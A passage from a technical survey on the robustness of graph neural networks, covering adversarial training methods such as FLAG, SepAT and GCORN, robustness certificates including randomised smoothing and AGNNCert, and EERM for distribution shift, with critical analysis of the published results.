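The effect is easiest to see for a node without links. Suppose it has one strong feature, with a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and 100 weak features, each with a mean of +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B. Every feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The best classifier on clean data gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean in class A and is right 87% of the time.

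An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.9. The same change turns each weak feature's mean from 0.05 to −0.05, so the weak features now point to the wrong class, and accuracy falls to 72%. The best weights against this attacker are zero for the weak features, which raises accuracy under attack to 82%. Accuracy on clean data drops three points to 84%, because the weak features contain some information.

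### FLAG: better accuracy on clean data

*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same adversarial training loop to improve accuracy on unperturbed test data. Its method, FLAG, treats the attacked features as extra training examples that reduce overfitting.

FLAG reduces the computation needed for the inner search by using each backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the features and the weights. ΔX starts as small random noise. At each step, FLAG uses the feature gradient to move every entry of ΔX by α, and stores the weight gradient. After three steps, it updates the weights with the average of the stored gradients. The network therefore trains on both weak and strong perturbations, whereas standard adversarial training uses only the final, strongest one.

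FLAG also drops the projection that keeps PGD within its budget. Kong and colleagues argue that node features, unlike images, have no accepted threshold for an invisible change. The number of steps still limits the perturbation, since three steps of size α can change an entry by at most 3α.

The table shows scores without and with FLAG on three large graphs. The ogbn-proteins scores are ROC-AUC and the others are accuracy, both in per cent. DeeperGCN is a GNN with many more layers than a standard GCN.

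| Network | ogbn-products | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74 → 72.04 | 72.51 → 71.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 → 79.36 | 71.49 → 72.19 | 77.68 → 76.57 |
| GAT | 79.45 → 81.76 | 73.65 → 73.71 | – |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 → 81.93 | 71.92 → 72.14 | 85.80 → 85.96 |

FLAG's gains are mostly below one point, and GAT's gain on ogbn-arxiv is smaller than the variation between runs. On ogbn-proteins, FLAG made two of the three networks worse. That graph has no node features, so experimenters have to construct them. Kong and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples help when features are discrete, like word indicators, but can do harm when features are continuous.

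The ogbn-arxiv test set contains newer papers than the training set, so its column also gives a rough idea of how much FLAG helps under distribution shift. A GCN loses 1.8 points when the papers are split by date instead of at random, and FLAG adds 0.3 points. This small gain may come from less overfitting in general. The scores in the table don't show whether FLAG helps against an attacker.

### A flawed test: seeing the test nodes during training

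On Cora and similar graphs, the network usually has access to the test nodes' features and links during training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that this makes perfect robustness trivial. A network can store the clean training graph and, at test time, replace whatever graph it receives with the stored copy. Its predictions are then the same with or without an attack, and its clean accuracy does not fall. Their experiments attack links, but the proof also covers feature attacks because the stored copy includes the node features.

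Such a network would be impractical because it couldn't respond to new data, but ordinary adversarial training can benefit from the same flaw in a less obvious way. Earlier studies often combined it with self-training, in which one network labels the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph and a second network trains on those labels. The second network therefore learns the first network's predictions for the test nodes from before any attack.

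Gosch and colleagues tested the separate effects of self-training and adversarial training on a GCN on Cora, with attacks on 10% of the links. Self-training produced most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the network less robust than ordinary training did.

They also trained a more flexible network, GPRGNN, in the same way. It first transforms each node's features separately into a matrix H and then computes

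scores = Σ_k γ_k Â^k H

The network's trainable coefficients γ_k set how much weight it gives to nodes k links away. After training against very strong link attacks, the network's accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under attack. It had learned to rely on each node's own features and had memorised which features went with which label.

Memorising the node features would not protect a network against a feature attack, because the attacker changes those features. The network could instead take the shortcut of ignoring the features and using only the links, as DeepWalk does. A defence tested only on feature attacks could therefore appear strong while leaving the network fully exposed to changes in the links.

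Gosch and colleagues recommend keeping the validation and test nodes out of training. Under this stricter test on Cora-ML, the flexible network lost about a quarter as much accuracy to link attacks after adversarial training as after ordinary training. Adversarial training can therefore work, and their criticism applies to how earlier studies measured robustness. They didn't test feature attacks, so it is unknown whether a network with trainable γ_k would gain as much against them.

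They also criticise attack budgets that apply only to the graph as a whole. On Cora-ML, 5% of the links amounts to 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six links, so an attacker could completely rewire many neighbourhoods. A whole-graph feature budget has the same weakness. With the norm limit of 10 that Mafi and colleagues use, an attacker could use the whole budget on one Cora paper, whose 20 words, coded as 0/1 features, have a norm of only about 4.5. Training against such attacks may teach the network to resist changes that no real attacker would make.

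### SepAT: a formula in place of the search

Mafi and colleagues also propose a defence, SepAT, that avoids the inner search. It uses their closed-form attack on the linearised network, ΔX* = δ v₁w₁ᵀ, where v₁ depends only on the links and w₁ is the feature direction that the combined weights magnify most. The training loss is the usual classification loss on clean data and a standard weight penalty, plus

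(β / m) · Σ_u ( ‖f(X + ΔX*)_u − f(X)_u‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*)_u − f(X)_u‖² )

where u runs over the m labelled nodes and β is 0.25. The extra term penalises any change in the output, even one towards the correct class. It includes both signs of the perturbation because ReLU can pass on an increase while cutting off a decrease.

The direction w₁ changes with the weights, so SepAT updates it at every training step. One multiplication by WWᵀ is enough because the weights change only slightly between steps, and the factor v₁ never changes. Each training step therefore needs the network's output for only two perturbed copies of the graph, instead of 40 rounds of gradient ascent. Mafi and colleagues raise δ gradually from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the data because training became erratic when they used the full perturbation from the start.

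The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean data and under SepAttack with a budget of 10.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

On Cora, SepAT raises accuracy under attack by 25.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by half a point, although the defended network still loses half of its accuracy when attacked. The tradeoff is poor on PubMed, where SepAT lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.0.

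Mafi and colleagues suggest that SepAT does little on PubMed because it addresses only the feature direction w₁, while most of the damage there comes from how the attack distributes its changes over the nodes. This explanation doesn't fit their formula, in which the training perturbation includes v₁ and so has the same distribution over nodes as the attack. Another possible reason is that the penalty covers only labelled nodes. The training split labels 20 nodes per class, which is 5.2% of the nodes on Cora, 3.6% on CiteSeer and 0.3% on PubMed. SepAT's gains shrink in the same order, but three datasets are too few to establish a cause.

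Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT against the same kind of attack they used to train it, which is the larger problem. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate it against attacks designed to use other directions. PGD, which searches for its own directions, did more damage than SepAttack to ordinary networks on all four citation graphs in their earlier comparison, but the results for SepAT don't include PGD.

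SepAT might resist some other directions anyway. In a linear network, the penalty lowers the gain along the strongest direction until a second direction becomes equally strong. The formula then selects the second direction, so training could lower several of the largest gains over many steps. A ReLU network, however, can satisfy the penalty while remaining sensitive. In the earlier example of a network that outputs |x|, the combined weight is zero, so the formula gives no direction to attack, although the output still changes with x. Training against the formula could therefore favour weights that leave the network sensitive in ways the formula doesn't detect.

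### Does it help to make the weights smaller?

A simpler defence would penalise the largest gain of the combined weights W directly. Mafi and colleagues reject this because rescaling W changes margins and attack effects equally. They conclude that the penalty would only shrink all the weights.

Penalising large weights can make a network less sensitive to feature changes when the penalty is combined with a classification loss, which favours large margins. Suppose class A has features (1, 1) and class B has (−1, −1). Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give class A a score of 1, but the second weight vector is shorter, so an attacker has to move the features by 1.41 instead of 1 to bring the score to zero. Minimising the classification loss plus the penalty therefore favours (0.5, 0.5). Rescaling (1, 0) to (0.5, 0) also reduces the penalty, but it doesn't improve robustness.

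The same objection applies to SepAT, since shrinking all the weights also shrinks the output changes it penalises. In both methods, the classification loss prevents the network from simply shrinking its weights.

### GCORN: equal gain in every direction

Abbahaddou and colleagues control the weights through the architecture of their network, GCORN. Each layer's weight matrix is close to orthonormal, so its columns have length of about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Such a matrix scales all the directions it responds to by nearly the same factor.

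Their argument starts from the chance that a random perturbation within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold σ. They call a network robust in expectation if this chance is at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the chance can't exceed the average movement divided by σ. The average movement in turn can't exceed the largest possible one, which they bound by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, the budget ε and the sum over walks ŵ. This gives

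γ = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ · ε · ŵ / σ

For two layers with norms of 2, ε = 0.1, ŵ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bound is 0.8. Lowering both norms to 1 reduces it to 0.2.

A low chance of harm from random changes is a much weaker guarantee than safety from an attacker, as the earlier comparison of random and chosen perturbations showed. Abbahaddou and colleagues state that robustness in expectation implies robustness in the worst case, but they estimate their measure from 100 random perturbations per graph, which would almost never include the harmful ones. The bound is more useful than the measure because it limits the output change for every perturbation.

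To make the weights nearly orthonormal, GCORN first divides each matrix by its largest gain. It then repeats the update

W ← W ( I + ½ (I − WᵀW) )

at every forward pass. An update turns a gain of s into s(3 − s²)/2, which leaves a gain of 1 unchanged and raises smaller ones. If a matrix has gains of 2 and 1, for example, the division turns them into 1 and 0.5. Three updates leave the first at 1 and raise the second to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. Every step is differentiable, so training takes the correction into account. The cost depends on the size of the weight matrices and not on the size of the graph. Training on Cora took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8, while on ogbn-arxiv the difference was less than 1%.

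Orthonormal weights don't guarantee a small γ. Orthonormality fixes the spectral norm at 1, but the bound uses norms based on the sums of absolute values in a matrix's rows or columns. On Cora, a column of 1,433 weights with length 1 can have absolute values that sum to anywhere between 1 and 38.

A more direct argument for orthonormal weight matrices is that they can't increase the Frobenius norm of a perturbation, and neither can ReLU or multiplying by Â. So the total change in the output of such layers can't exceed the total change in the features, however many layers there are.

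### Are orthonormal weights just smaller weights?

The objection about shrinking weights doesn't apply directly to GCORN, because it changes the ratios between gains. Suppose a network's score gap is a + 3b, where a and b measure two perpendicular feature directions. On clean data, a is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and b is always 0. The margin is therefore 1, and a perturbation of length 0.32 in the worst direction overturns the prediction. Halving both weights leaves that length unchanged, but making the gains equal, so that the gap is a + b, raises it to 0.71.

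Equal gains can also make a network less robust. If b identifies the class and a is always 0, the gap a + 3b has a margin of 3, and changing the prediction takes a perturbation of length 0.95. With equal gains, it takes only 0.71. Training tends to raise the gain in directions that help classification, so this case is at least as natural as one where equal gains help.

Later layers can also undo the equalisation. Abbahaddou and colleagues end their networks with an ordinary feed-forward network, which the theorem for GCN layers doesn't cover. If its weights are unconstrained, it can again give b three times the weight of a. So the algebra doesn't show whether orthonormal layers help in practice.

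### GCORN under three kinds of attack

Abbahaddou and colleagues tested random noise, PGD with access to the network's weights, and Nettack on 40 target nodes. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, with the noise at its stronger setting. Parseval regularisation also makes weights nearly orthonormal, while AirGNN defends the network by changing how it combines node features.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | AirGNN | Parseval | GCORN |
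|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Noise | 41.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Cora | PGD | 54.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Cora | Nettack | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | Noise | 38.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| CiteSeer | PGD | 52.3 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| CiteSeer | Nettack | 55.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | Noise | 60.1 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| PubMed | PGD | 66.1 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
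| PubMed | Nettack | 60.0 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Noise | 66.4 | 62.7 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | PGD | 67.5 | 55.7 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Nettack | 49.2 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

GCORN has the highest accuracy in all but one row of the table. On Cora, where clean accuracies are also available, PGD lowers the GCN's accuracy by 25.1 points (from 79.2% to 54.1%) and GCORN's by only 7.7 points (from 78.8% to 71.1%). GCORN's clean accuracy is 0.4 points below the GCN's. GCORN has similar benefits for classifying whole graphs. On the protein dataset PROTEINS, it raises accuracy under PGD from 56.7% to 65.4%, with no loss on clean data.

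Two ways of making the weights nearly orthonormal both help on the three smaller graphs, which suggests that scaling all feature directions about equally matters. A control GCN with stronger ordinary weight decay would show how much of the benefit comes from smaller weights alone.

Some of GCORN's advantages over other defences are too small to be meaningful. Under Nettack on Cora, it beats Parseval regularisation by 0.8 points, about a third of the difference that one target node makes. For ogbn-arxiv, Abbahaddou and colleagues used a version with 31,971 of the 169,343 papers. Noise and PGD hardly affect the ordinary GCN on this version, so a defence has little to recover.

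The noise does more damage to the GCN than PGD on all four graphs, though one would expect PGD to do more damage with changes of the same size. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per feature, it moves each Cora paper's feature vector by a distance of about 38, more than eight times the norm of a 20-word paper with 0/1 features. The experiments therefore allowed PGD far smaller changes than the noise, so GCORN's score under PGD isn't its worst-case score for changes as large as the noise.

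### AirGNN: limiting a node's own influence

AirGNN (2021) targets nodes whose features look abnormal. Many GNNs have a residual connection, which adds a node's original features back after each round of averaging so the node keeps some individual information. If an attacker has changed those features, the residual connection adds the changed values back.

AirGNN adjusts the strength of each node's connection to its original features, so that nodes with abnormal features are smoothed more than normal ones. The original features can pull a node away from its smoothed value by no more than a fixed distance. If that distance is 0.5, a node whose features differ from the smoothed value by 0.4 keeps them in full. An attacked node that differs by 5 keeps only a tenth of the difference, so its neighbours largely determine its vector.

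Applying extra smoothing to nodes whose features differ from their neighbours' helps when an attacker edits isolated nodes. If the attacker makes the same edit to a whole neighbourhood, the edited nodes resemble one another and none looks abnormal. On heterophilous graphs, an unattacked node may differ from its neighbours as much as an attacked one, and the extra smoothing then removes useful information.

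In experiments by Abbahaddou and colleagues, AirGNN raised accuracy under PGD by 14.1 points on Cora and 4.7 on PubMed, but on ogbn-arxiv it was less accurate than the undefended GCN under both noise and PGD. They limited AirGNN to two rounds of averaging to match the other networks, which may have weakened a defence that relies on averaging. They also don't report its clean accuracy, so the low scores could reflect a less accurate network rather than a successful attack.

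### How depth, weights and budget affect robustness

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss on labelled nodes, but a network can resist attacks on those nodes and fail on others. For a simple model, the size of this gap follows from the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. Consider a linear classifier on averaged features of length at most R, with a weight vector of length at most B and m independent labelled examples. An attacker who can move each average by δ lowers the margin by up to δB. The complexity of the worst-case margins is then at most

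B·R/√m + B·δ/(2√m)

The first term is the usual one without an attacker. A budget of a quarter of the feature length adds an eighth to it. The bound grows with the budget and the size of the weights, and shrinks as the number of labels increases. For several layers, similar arguments give a bound with a product of layer norms in place of B. If every layer has a norm of 2, going from two layers to four raises that product from 4 to 16, but if every norm is 1, it stays at 1.

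The experiments support only some of the bound's predictions. Lowering the gains helped in Abbahaddou and colleagues' tests of GCORN, but all their networks had two graph layers, so the tests didn't check the prediction about depth. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training can fail with few labels, which fits the role of m. Self-training supplied many more labels and raised robustness, but it also leaked information about the test nodes, so the improvement doesn't clearly support the bound.

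Accuracy does not fall in proportion to the perturbation budget. When Abbahaddou and colleagues doubled the noise on Cora, the GCN's accuracy loss rose from 10.8 to 37.5 points and GCORN's from 1.7 to 21.2. Norm bounds limit how far the scores can move, but accuracy falls only when they move farther than the classification margins. GCORN's margins absorbed nearly all of the weaker noise but much less of the stronger noise. Its accuracy advantage over the GCN still grew, from 8.7 to 15.9 points.

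## Can robustness to feature changes be proved?

Robustness can be proved for a single prediction and a stated budget. The proof, called a certificate, shows that no feature perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. GCORN's expected robustness bounds an average over random perturbations, so it does not certify individual nodes. Methods for certifying GNNs either use the network's weights to bound its scores or take a vote over its predictions on many altered copies of the graph.

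### Bounding the worst margin

Zügner and Günnemann published the first certificate for node features in 2019. It covers GCNs with 0/1 features and fixed links, and it uses the budgets described earlier, with at most q flips per node and Q in total. For a predicted class y and a rival class c, the worst margin is

m = min over permitted ΔX of [ score_y(X + ΔX) − score_c(X + ΔX) ]

If m is positive for every rival, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

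The exact minimum is hard to find because ReLU units can switch on or off, so Zügner and Günnemann solve an easier, relaxed problem whose minimum can't be higher than m. They first compute the lowest and highest input that each hidden unit can receive under the budget. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, ReLU is linear over it and needs no approximation. If the input can range from −1 to 3, the relaxed problem allows any output between the true ReLU value and the straight line from 0 (at −1) to 3 (at 3). At an input of 1, for example, the true output is 1, but the relaxed problem allows anything from 1 to 1.5.

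The relaxed problem includes every output the real network can produce, plus some it can't, so a positive minimum proves robustness. A negative minimum is inconclusive because it may come from an output the real network can't produce. Zügner and Günnemann also let the features take values between 0 and 1, but this doesn't loosen the bound because they prove that at least one optimal solution uses only 0 and 1.

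The relaxed problem is a linear program, so a standard technique called duality gives a lower bound on its minimum without solving it. For example, if a and b can't be negative and must add up to at least 4, then 2a + 3b is at least 2(a + b), which is at least 8. The certificate uses multipliers like the 2 in 2(a + b). A poor choice of multipliers loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong, so Zügner and Günnemann can use a fixed formula for most of them. Computing a certificate then takes about as much computation as running the network once per class.

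The same calculation also produces a perturbation that may change the real network's prediction. If it does, the node is provably vulnerable. With ordinary training and Q = 12, Zügner and Günnemann certified 54% of the nodes on Cora-ML as robust and showed that about a quarter were vulnerable. On CiteSeer, they certified 17% and showed that about two thirds were vulnerable. They set q to 1% of the number of features, which is 28 words on Cora-ML and 37 on CiteSeer, so the attacker could make all 12 changes in a single paper.

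The approximation gets worse in deeper networks because the ranges for later layers treat hidden units as if each could reach its extreme independently. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1. Separate ranges put their difference anywhere between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The polyhedra-based method in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) bounds units by linear expressions instead of fixed numbers, so that shared terms like x can cancel.

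### Training the network to be certifiable

The lower bound on the margin changes smoothly enough with the weights to train on. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual loss when a labelled node's bound falls below 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence between two classes. For unlabelled nodes, they use the predicted class and a lower threshold of 0.4, or 60% confidence, because the prediction may be wrong. The table shows the percentage of nodes certified at Q = 12.

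| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty on labelled nodes | Penalty on all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17 | 54 | 76 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 74 | 91 |
| PubMed | 15 | 62 | 63 |

Accuracy on the unlabelled nodes changed by at most one point. Training for 48 flips instead of 12 lowered accuracy on CiteSeer only from 68% to 66%.

The last column overstates what to expect on new papers, because training enforced stable predictions on the same unlabelled nodes that Zügner and Günnemann then certified. The middle column, a fairer guide, still shows a large gain on all three graphs.

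Some of the certified predictions are wrong. On CiteSeer, the network trained with the penalty on all nodes classifies about 71% of all papers, labelled and unlabelled, correctly, but 76% have certificates. At least 5% of the papers therefore have a wrong prediction that no attack within the budget can change. On Cora-ML the figure is at least 6%.

Homophily partly determines which nodes are easy to certify. On Cora-ML with ordinary training, for almost every node that stayed certified at 50 or more flips, the network gave the same class to at least 80% of the nodes within two links. Nodes with a medium number of links were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that well-connected nodes give an attacker more places to make edits, while each neighbour of a poorly connected node has more influence.

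### Voting over randomly edited copies

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly changed copies of the graph, classifies the target in each and returns the class with the most votes. This doesn't require the network's weights. A few deliberate edits can shift the vote by only a limited amount, because many of the random copies already contain similar changes.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapts this method to sparse 0/1 features. A Cora-ML paper contains about 51 of the 2,879 vocabulary words. Flipping every entry with probability 0.1 would remove about five of these words and add about 283 random ones, which would far outnumber the original words. The adapted method therefore uses separate probabilities for removing and adding words. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, respectively, the noise removes about 30 words and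 adds about 28.

Suppose that the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "theory" and an attacker deletes one word from the paper. Before the attack, the noise removes that word from 60% of the copies. After the attack, the word is missing from 99% of them, because the noise puts it back in only 1%. Copies without the word are now 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 times as common. In the worst case, all the copies that were not classified as "theory" lacked the word, so their share rises from 10% to 16.5%, and "theory" still wins the majority vote.

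Adding a word is more dangerous. Only 1% of the copies contain the word before the attack, but 40% do afterwards. In the worst case, every copy with the word votes against "theory". The other opposing votes come from copies without the word. These votes shrink from 9% of the total to about 5.5%, because the share of copies without the word falls from 99% to 60%. The total vote against "theory" is then about 45.5%. Repeating the calculation for more words gives the largest possible opposing vote, as a percentage.

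| Words changed | Attacker deletes words | Attacker adds words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 66.9 |
| 3 | 44.9 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 74.1 | 87.9 |

The prediction is safe as long as the opposing vote stays below 50%, so the certificate covers three deletions or one addition. Once the votes are counted, the calculation takes no longer for a large graph than for a small one, because it depends only on the vote, the two noise probabilities and the number of changed words.

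With these noise probabilities, Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN's predictions against an average of 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions, apparently on Cora-ML. When every entry had the same 0.1 probability of being flipped, the average was only 2.0 for each. Certifying as many as ten deletions requires an almost unanimous vote, at least 99.7% in the example's calculation.

Such votes are possible because feature noise hardly harms the classifier. Accuracy differed by at most two points across the feature-noise settings, and stronger noise often made the smoothed classifier slightly more accurate than the original. Bojchevski and colleagues compare this effect to dropout, which randomly removes inputs during training to reduce overfitting. Random changes to the links, however, lowered accuracy.

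The main drawback is computation time. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million noisy copies, and certifying all the test nodes on Cora-ML took almost 25 minutes. A finite sample gives only an estimate of the vote, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. Among 1,000 certified nodes, up to ten certificates could be invalid on average. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original GCN run on a single copy of the graph.

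On Cora-ML, smoothing certified slightly more nodes than Zügner and Günnemann's method against deletions and fewer against additions. This comparison can't show which proof technique is tighter, because smoothing certifies the smoothed network, while Zügner and Günnemann's method certifies the original GCN.

### Why many predictions are easier to certify together

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a graph has to use one set of edits against all the nodes. Certificates computed separately for each node don't account for this constraint. Suppose 100 nodes have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and each prediction is certified up to seven flips in its neighbourhood. If the attacker has 40 flips in total, the separate certificates guarantee nothing, because 40 flips near any one node might change its prediction. But the attacker needs at least eight flips to change each prediction,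 so 40 flips can change at most five, and at least 95 will stay the same.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turn this argument into an optimisation problem. Let b_u be the number of flips at node u, and let p_v be the smallest number of flips for which node v has no individual certificate. The guaranteed number of unchanged predictions is the minimum, over all ways of distributing the flips, of

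the number of nodes v for which Σ_{u near v} b_u < p_v, subject to Σ_u b_u ≤ r

where r is the total budget and "near v" means close enough to affect the prediction for v. Schuchardt and colleagues relax the problem to a linear program, which is faster to solve and can only make the guarantee more cautious. The individual certificates can come from any method, including smoothing. An extra constraint can limit how many nodes the attacker controls.

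On CiteSeer, the collective certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. Across the graph's 3,327 papers, 351 changes is about one changed word for every ten papers. The certificate guarantees how many predictions stay unchanged, not which ones, so it doesn't protect a particular paper from an attacker who makes all the allowed changes in that paper's neighbourhood.

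The collective certificate's advantage over separate certificates shrinks when neighbourhoods overlap. A flip at a hub counts against every node near it, and in a GNN with many layers almost every node may be near every other. The certificate is still pessimistic because it counts flips without checking whether the same flips can harm several nodes at once. As with GAIM, an edit that works against one neighbour may not work against another.

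### Limiting whose messages get through

An attacker who has taken over an account can set its features to anything, so a budget of a few flipped words doesn't cover this attack. Certificates for this attacker limit how often the account's features reach the target. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues' *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2022) does this by randomly deleting links and masking the features of whole nodes before each vote. They call the certificate gray-box because it uses how messages travel along links but not the network's weights.

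Suppose each copy of the graph deletes a link with probability 0.7 and masks a node with probability 0.5. A hijacked neighbour with no other short route to the target reaches it in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the copies, and the attacker can change only the votes from those copies. If the true class leads by 70% to 20%, the worst result is 55% to 35%, so the prediction is safe. With two such neighbours, at least one reaches the target in about 28% of the copies, which could reverse the result.

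More distant attackers have less influence. The features of a node two links away have to pass through both links, so they reach the target in only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5% of the copies. The same vote is safe against six such nodes if each has its own route to the target. If the attacker edits the target's own features, only masking helps, and the changed features would remain in half of the copies.

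*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces the random copies with a fixed division of the graph, which removes the sampling error. In one version, a hash function sorts the nodes into T groups. Subgraph i contains every node with its features, but only nodes in group i can send messages. The network classifies the target in all T subgraphs, and the class with the most votes wins. Each node sends messages in only one subgraph, so changing the features of a node other than the target can change at most one vote. If 71 subgraphs vote for the winner and 20 for the runner-up, an attacker can rewrite all the features of any 25 other nodes without changing the result, because the winner would still lead by at least 46 to 45.

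This bound fails if the attacker edits the target node, although Li and Wang claim that it holds whichever nodes are edited. The target's features are present in every subgraph, so changing them can alter all the votes. A network that classifies each node by its own features alone is a counterexample. The proof shows only that an edited node doesn't affect other nodes in the subgraphs where it sends no messages. For node classification, the guarantee therefore covers influencer attacks but not direct attacks.

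The large certified budgets also come partly from ignoring the links. Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes remain correctly classified and certified when the attacker makes 200 changes. Surviving 200 changed votes requires a lead of about 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. A Cora-ML paper has fewer than six links on average, so it can receive messages from its neighbours in at most about six of those subgraphs. In the others, the network classifies the paper from its own features alone, so edits elsewhere in the graph can't do much harm to those votes.

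The division lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 82% on PubMed, but raised it from 66% to 67% on CiteSeer. Classifying PubMed's test nodes took 43 seconds instead of 0.02.

The problem with the target's own features doesn't arise when this version of AGNNCert classifies whole graphs, because each subgraph then leaves out the nodes from other groups. On PROTEINS, where the average graph has 39 nodes, Li and Wang certified some predictions against arbitrary changes to as many as 15 nodes and links combined. Changing more than a third of a graph's nodes could produce a protein with a different correct label, and the certified prediction would then be wrong.

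### When the attacker edits the training data

All the certificates so far assume that the trained weights stay fixed, so they don't cover poisoning attacks. A certificate against poisoning has to cover every network that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) addresses this problem for node features. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, in which a trained network's predictions depend on a table of similarities between nodes. The proof can bound how much the attacker's edits change these similarities, and then how much those changes can move a prediction, without training a network for each possible edit. The guarantee applies only to sufficiently wide networks, so an ordinary GCN with 32 hidden units may behave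 differently.

Other work certifies predictions against changes to the training labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers GNNs, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also covers partition aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote, so one poisoned label can change at most one vote. Neither certificate protects against false features, and partition aggregation is harder to use against false features in a GNN because a node's features are also used when training on its neighbours.

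### Predicted numbers and shifted graphs

The certificates described here are for classification. For regression, a certificate would have to guarantee that the output stays within a stated interval. Liu and colleagues' bound for traffic forecasts does this, but it is probably too loose to be useful.

The methods don't depend on classes. Zügner and Günnemann's relaxation bounds the difference between two scores, and the same steps could bound a single predicted number from above and below. Smoothing could use the median prediction instead of the most common class. In the earlier example with 0/1 features, suppose 90% of the noisy copies give a predicted value below 40. After any three deletions, at least 55% still do, so the median stays below 40. The operator would still have to decide how wide an interval is acceptable.

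A certificate is of little use against distribution shift because it covers only small changes to one particular input. On ogbn-arxiv, a certificate for a paper from 2017 doesn't apply to a paper from 2019. A new certificate for the 2019 paper would only prove that small edits to its features don't change the prediction, even if the shift has already made that prediction wrong.

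## Which methods preserve accuracy when the test graph has shifted?

Methods designed for distribution shift have often preserved little more accuracy than ordinary training. A large benchmark showed this in 2022, and it remains true of some later methods. Two newer methods show gains of up to 14 points on parts of the same benchmark, but the developers of one of them reported those figures.

Most of these methods change how the network trains. Invariant learning, for example, favours relations that hold across several environments. Test-time adaptation takes place after training, when the test graph is available but its labels aren't, and adjusts either the trained network or that graph.

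### EERM: training on artificial environments

In the earlier citation example, ordinary training relied partly on the citation count, which shifts from one environment to another. A network that relies on such a feature will have a higher loss in some environments than in others. Wu and colleagues therefore penalise differences in loss. Their 2022 method, EERM, minimises

Var_e[ L_e ] + β · mean_e[ L_e ]

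where L_e is the loss in environment e and β sets the weight of the average loss.

Suppose the citation count shifts by ε = 0 in one training environment and by ε = 2 in another. For papers without neighbours, and with weights that sum to 1, the mean squared error is (1 − θ₂)² + θ₂²(1 + ε²), where θ₂ is the weight of the citation count. Minimising the average error gives θ₂ = 0.25. Adding the variance term with β = 0.1 lowers θ₂ to 0.16, which reduces the error in a new environment with ε = 4 from 1.63 to 1.15. A network that uses only the venue has an error of 1.

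Wu and colleagues state that, in their example, minimising only the variance of the loss across environments gives the ideal weights of 1 for the venue and 0 for the citation count. This can't be quite right, because a network that predicts zero for every paper also has the same loss in every environment. Ruling out such useless solutions requires minimising the average loss too.

The objective needs several environments, but node-level tasks often have only one training graph. EERM creates the others with a set of generators, each of which adds and deletes links in a copy of the training graph, up to a limit. Training alternates between two steps:

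1. The generators change their edits to make the losses on the copies differ more.
2. The network adjusts its weights to lower the variance and the average of those losses.

Adding a link is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so the generators learn by trial and error with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method.

The generators leave the features and labels unchanged, which limits the environments they can create. In the citation example, every paper's citation count includes the same shift ε. Averaging over different neighbours still leaves ε in the result, so editing the links cannot simulate a new value of ε.

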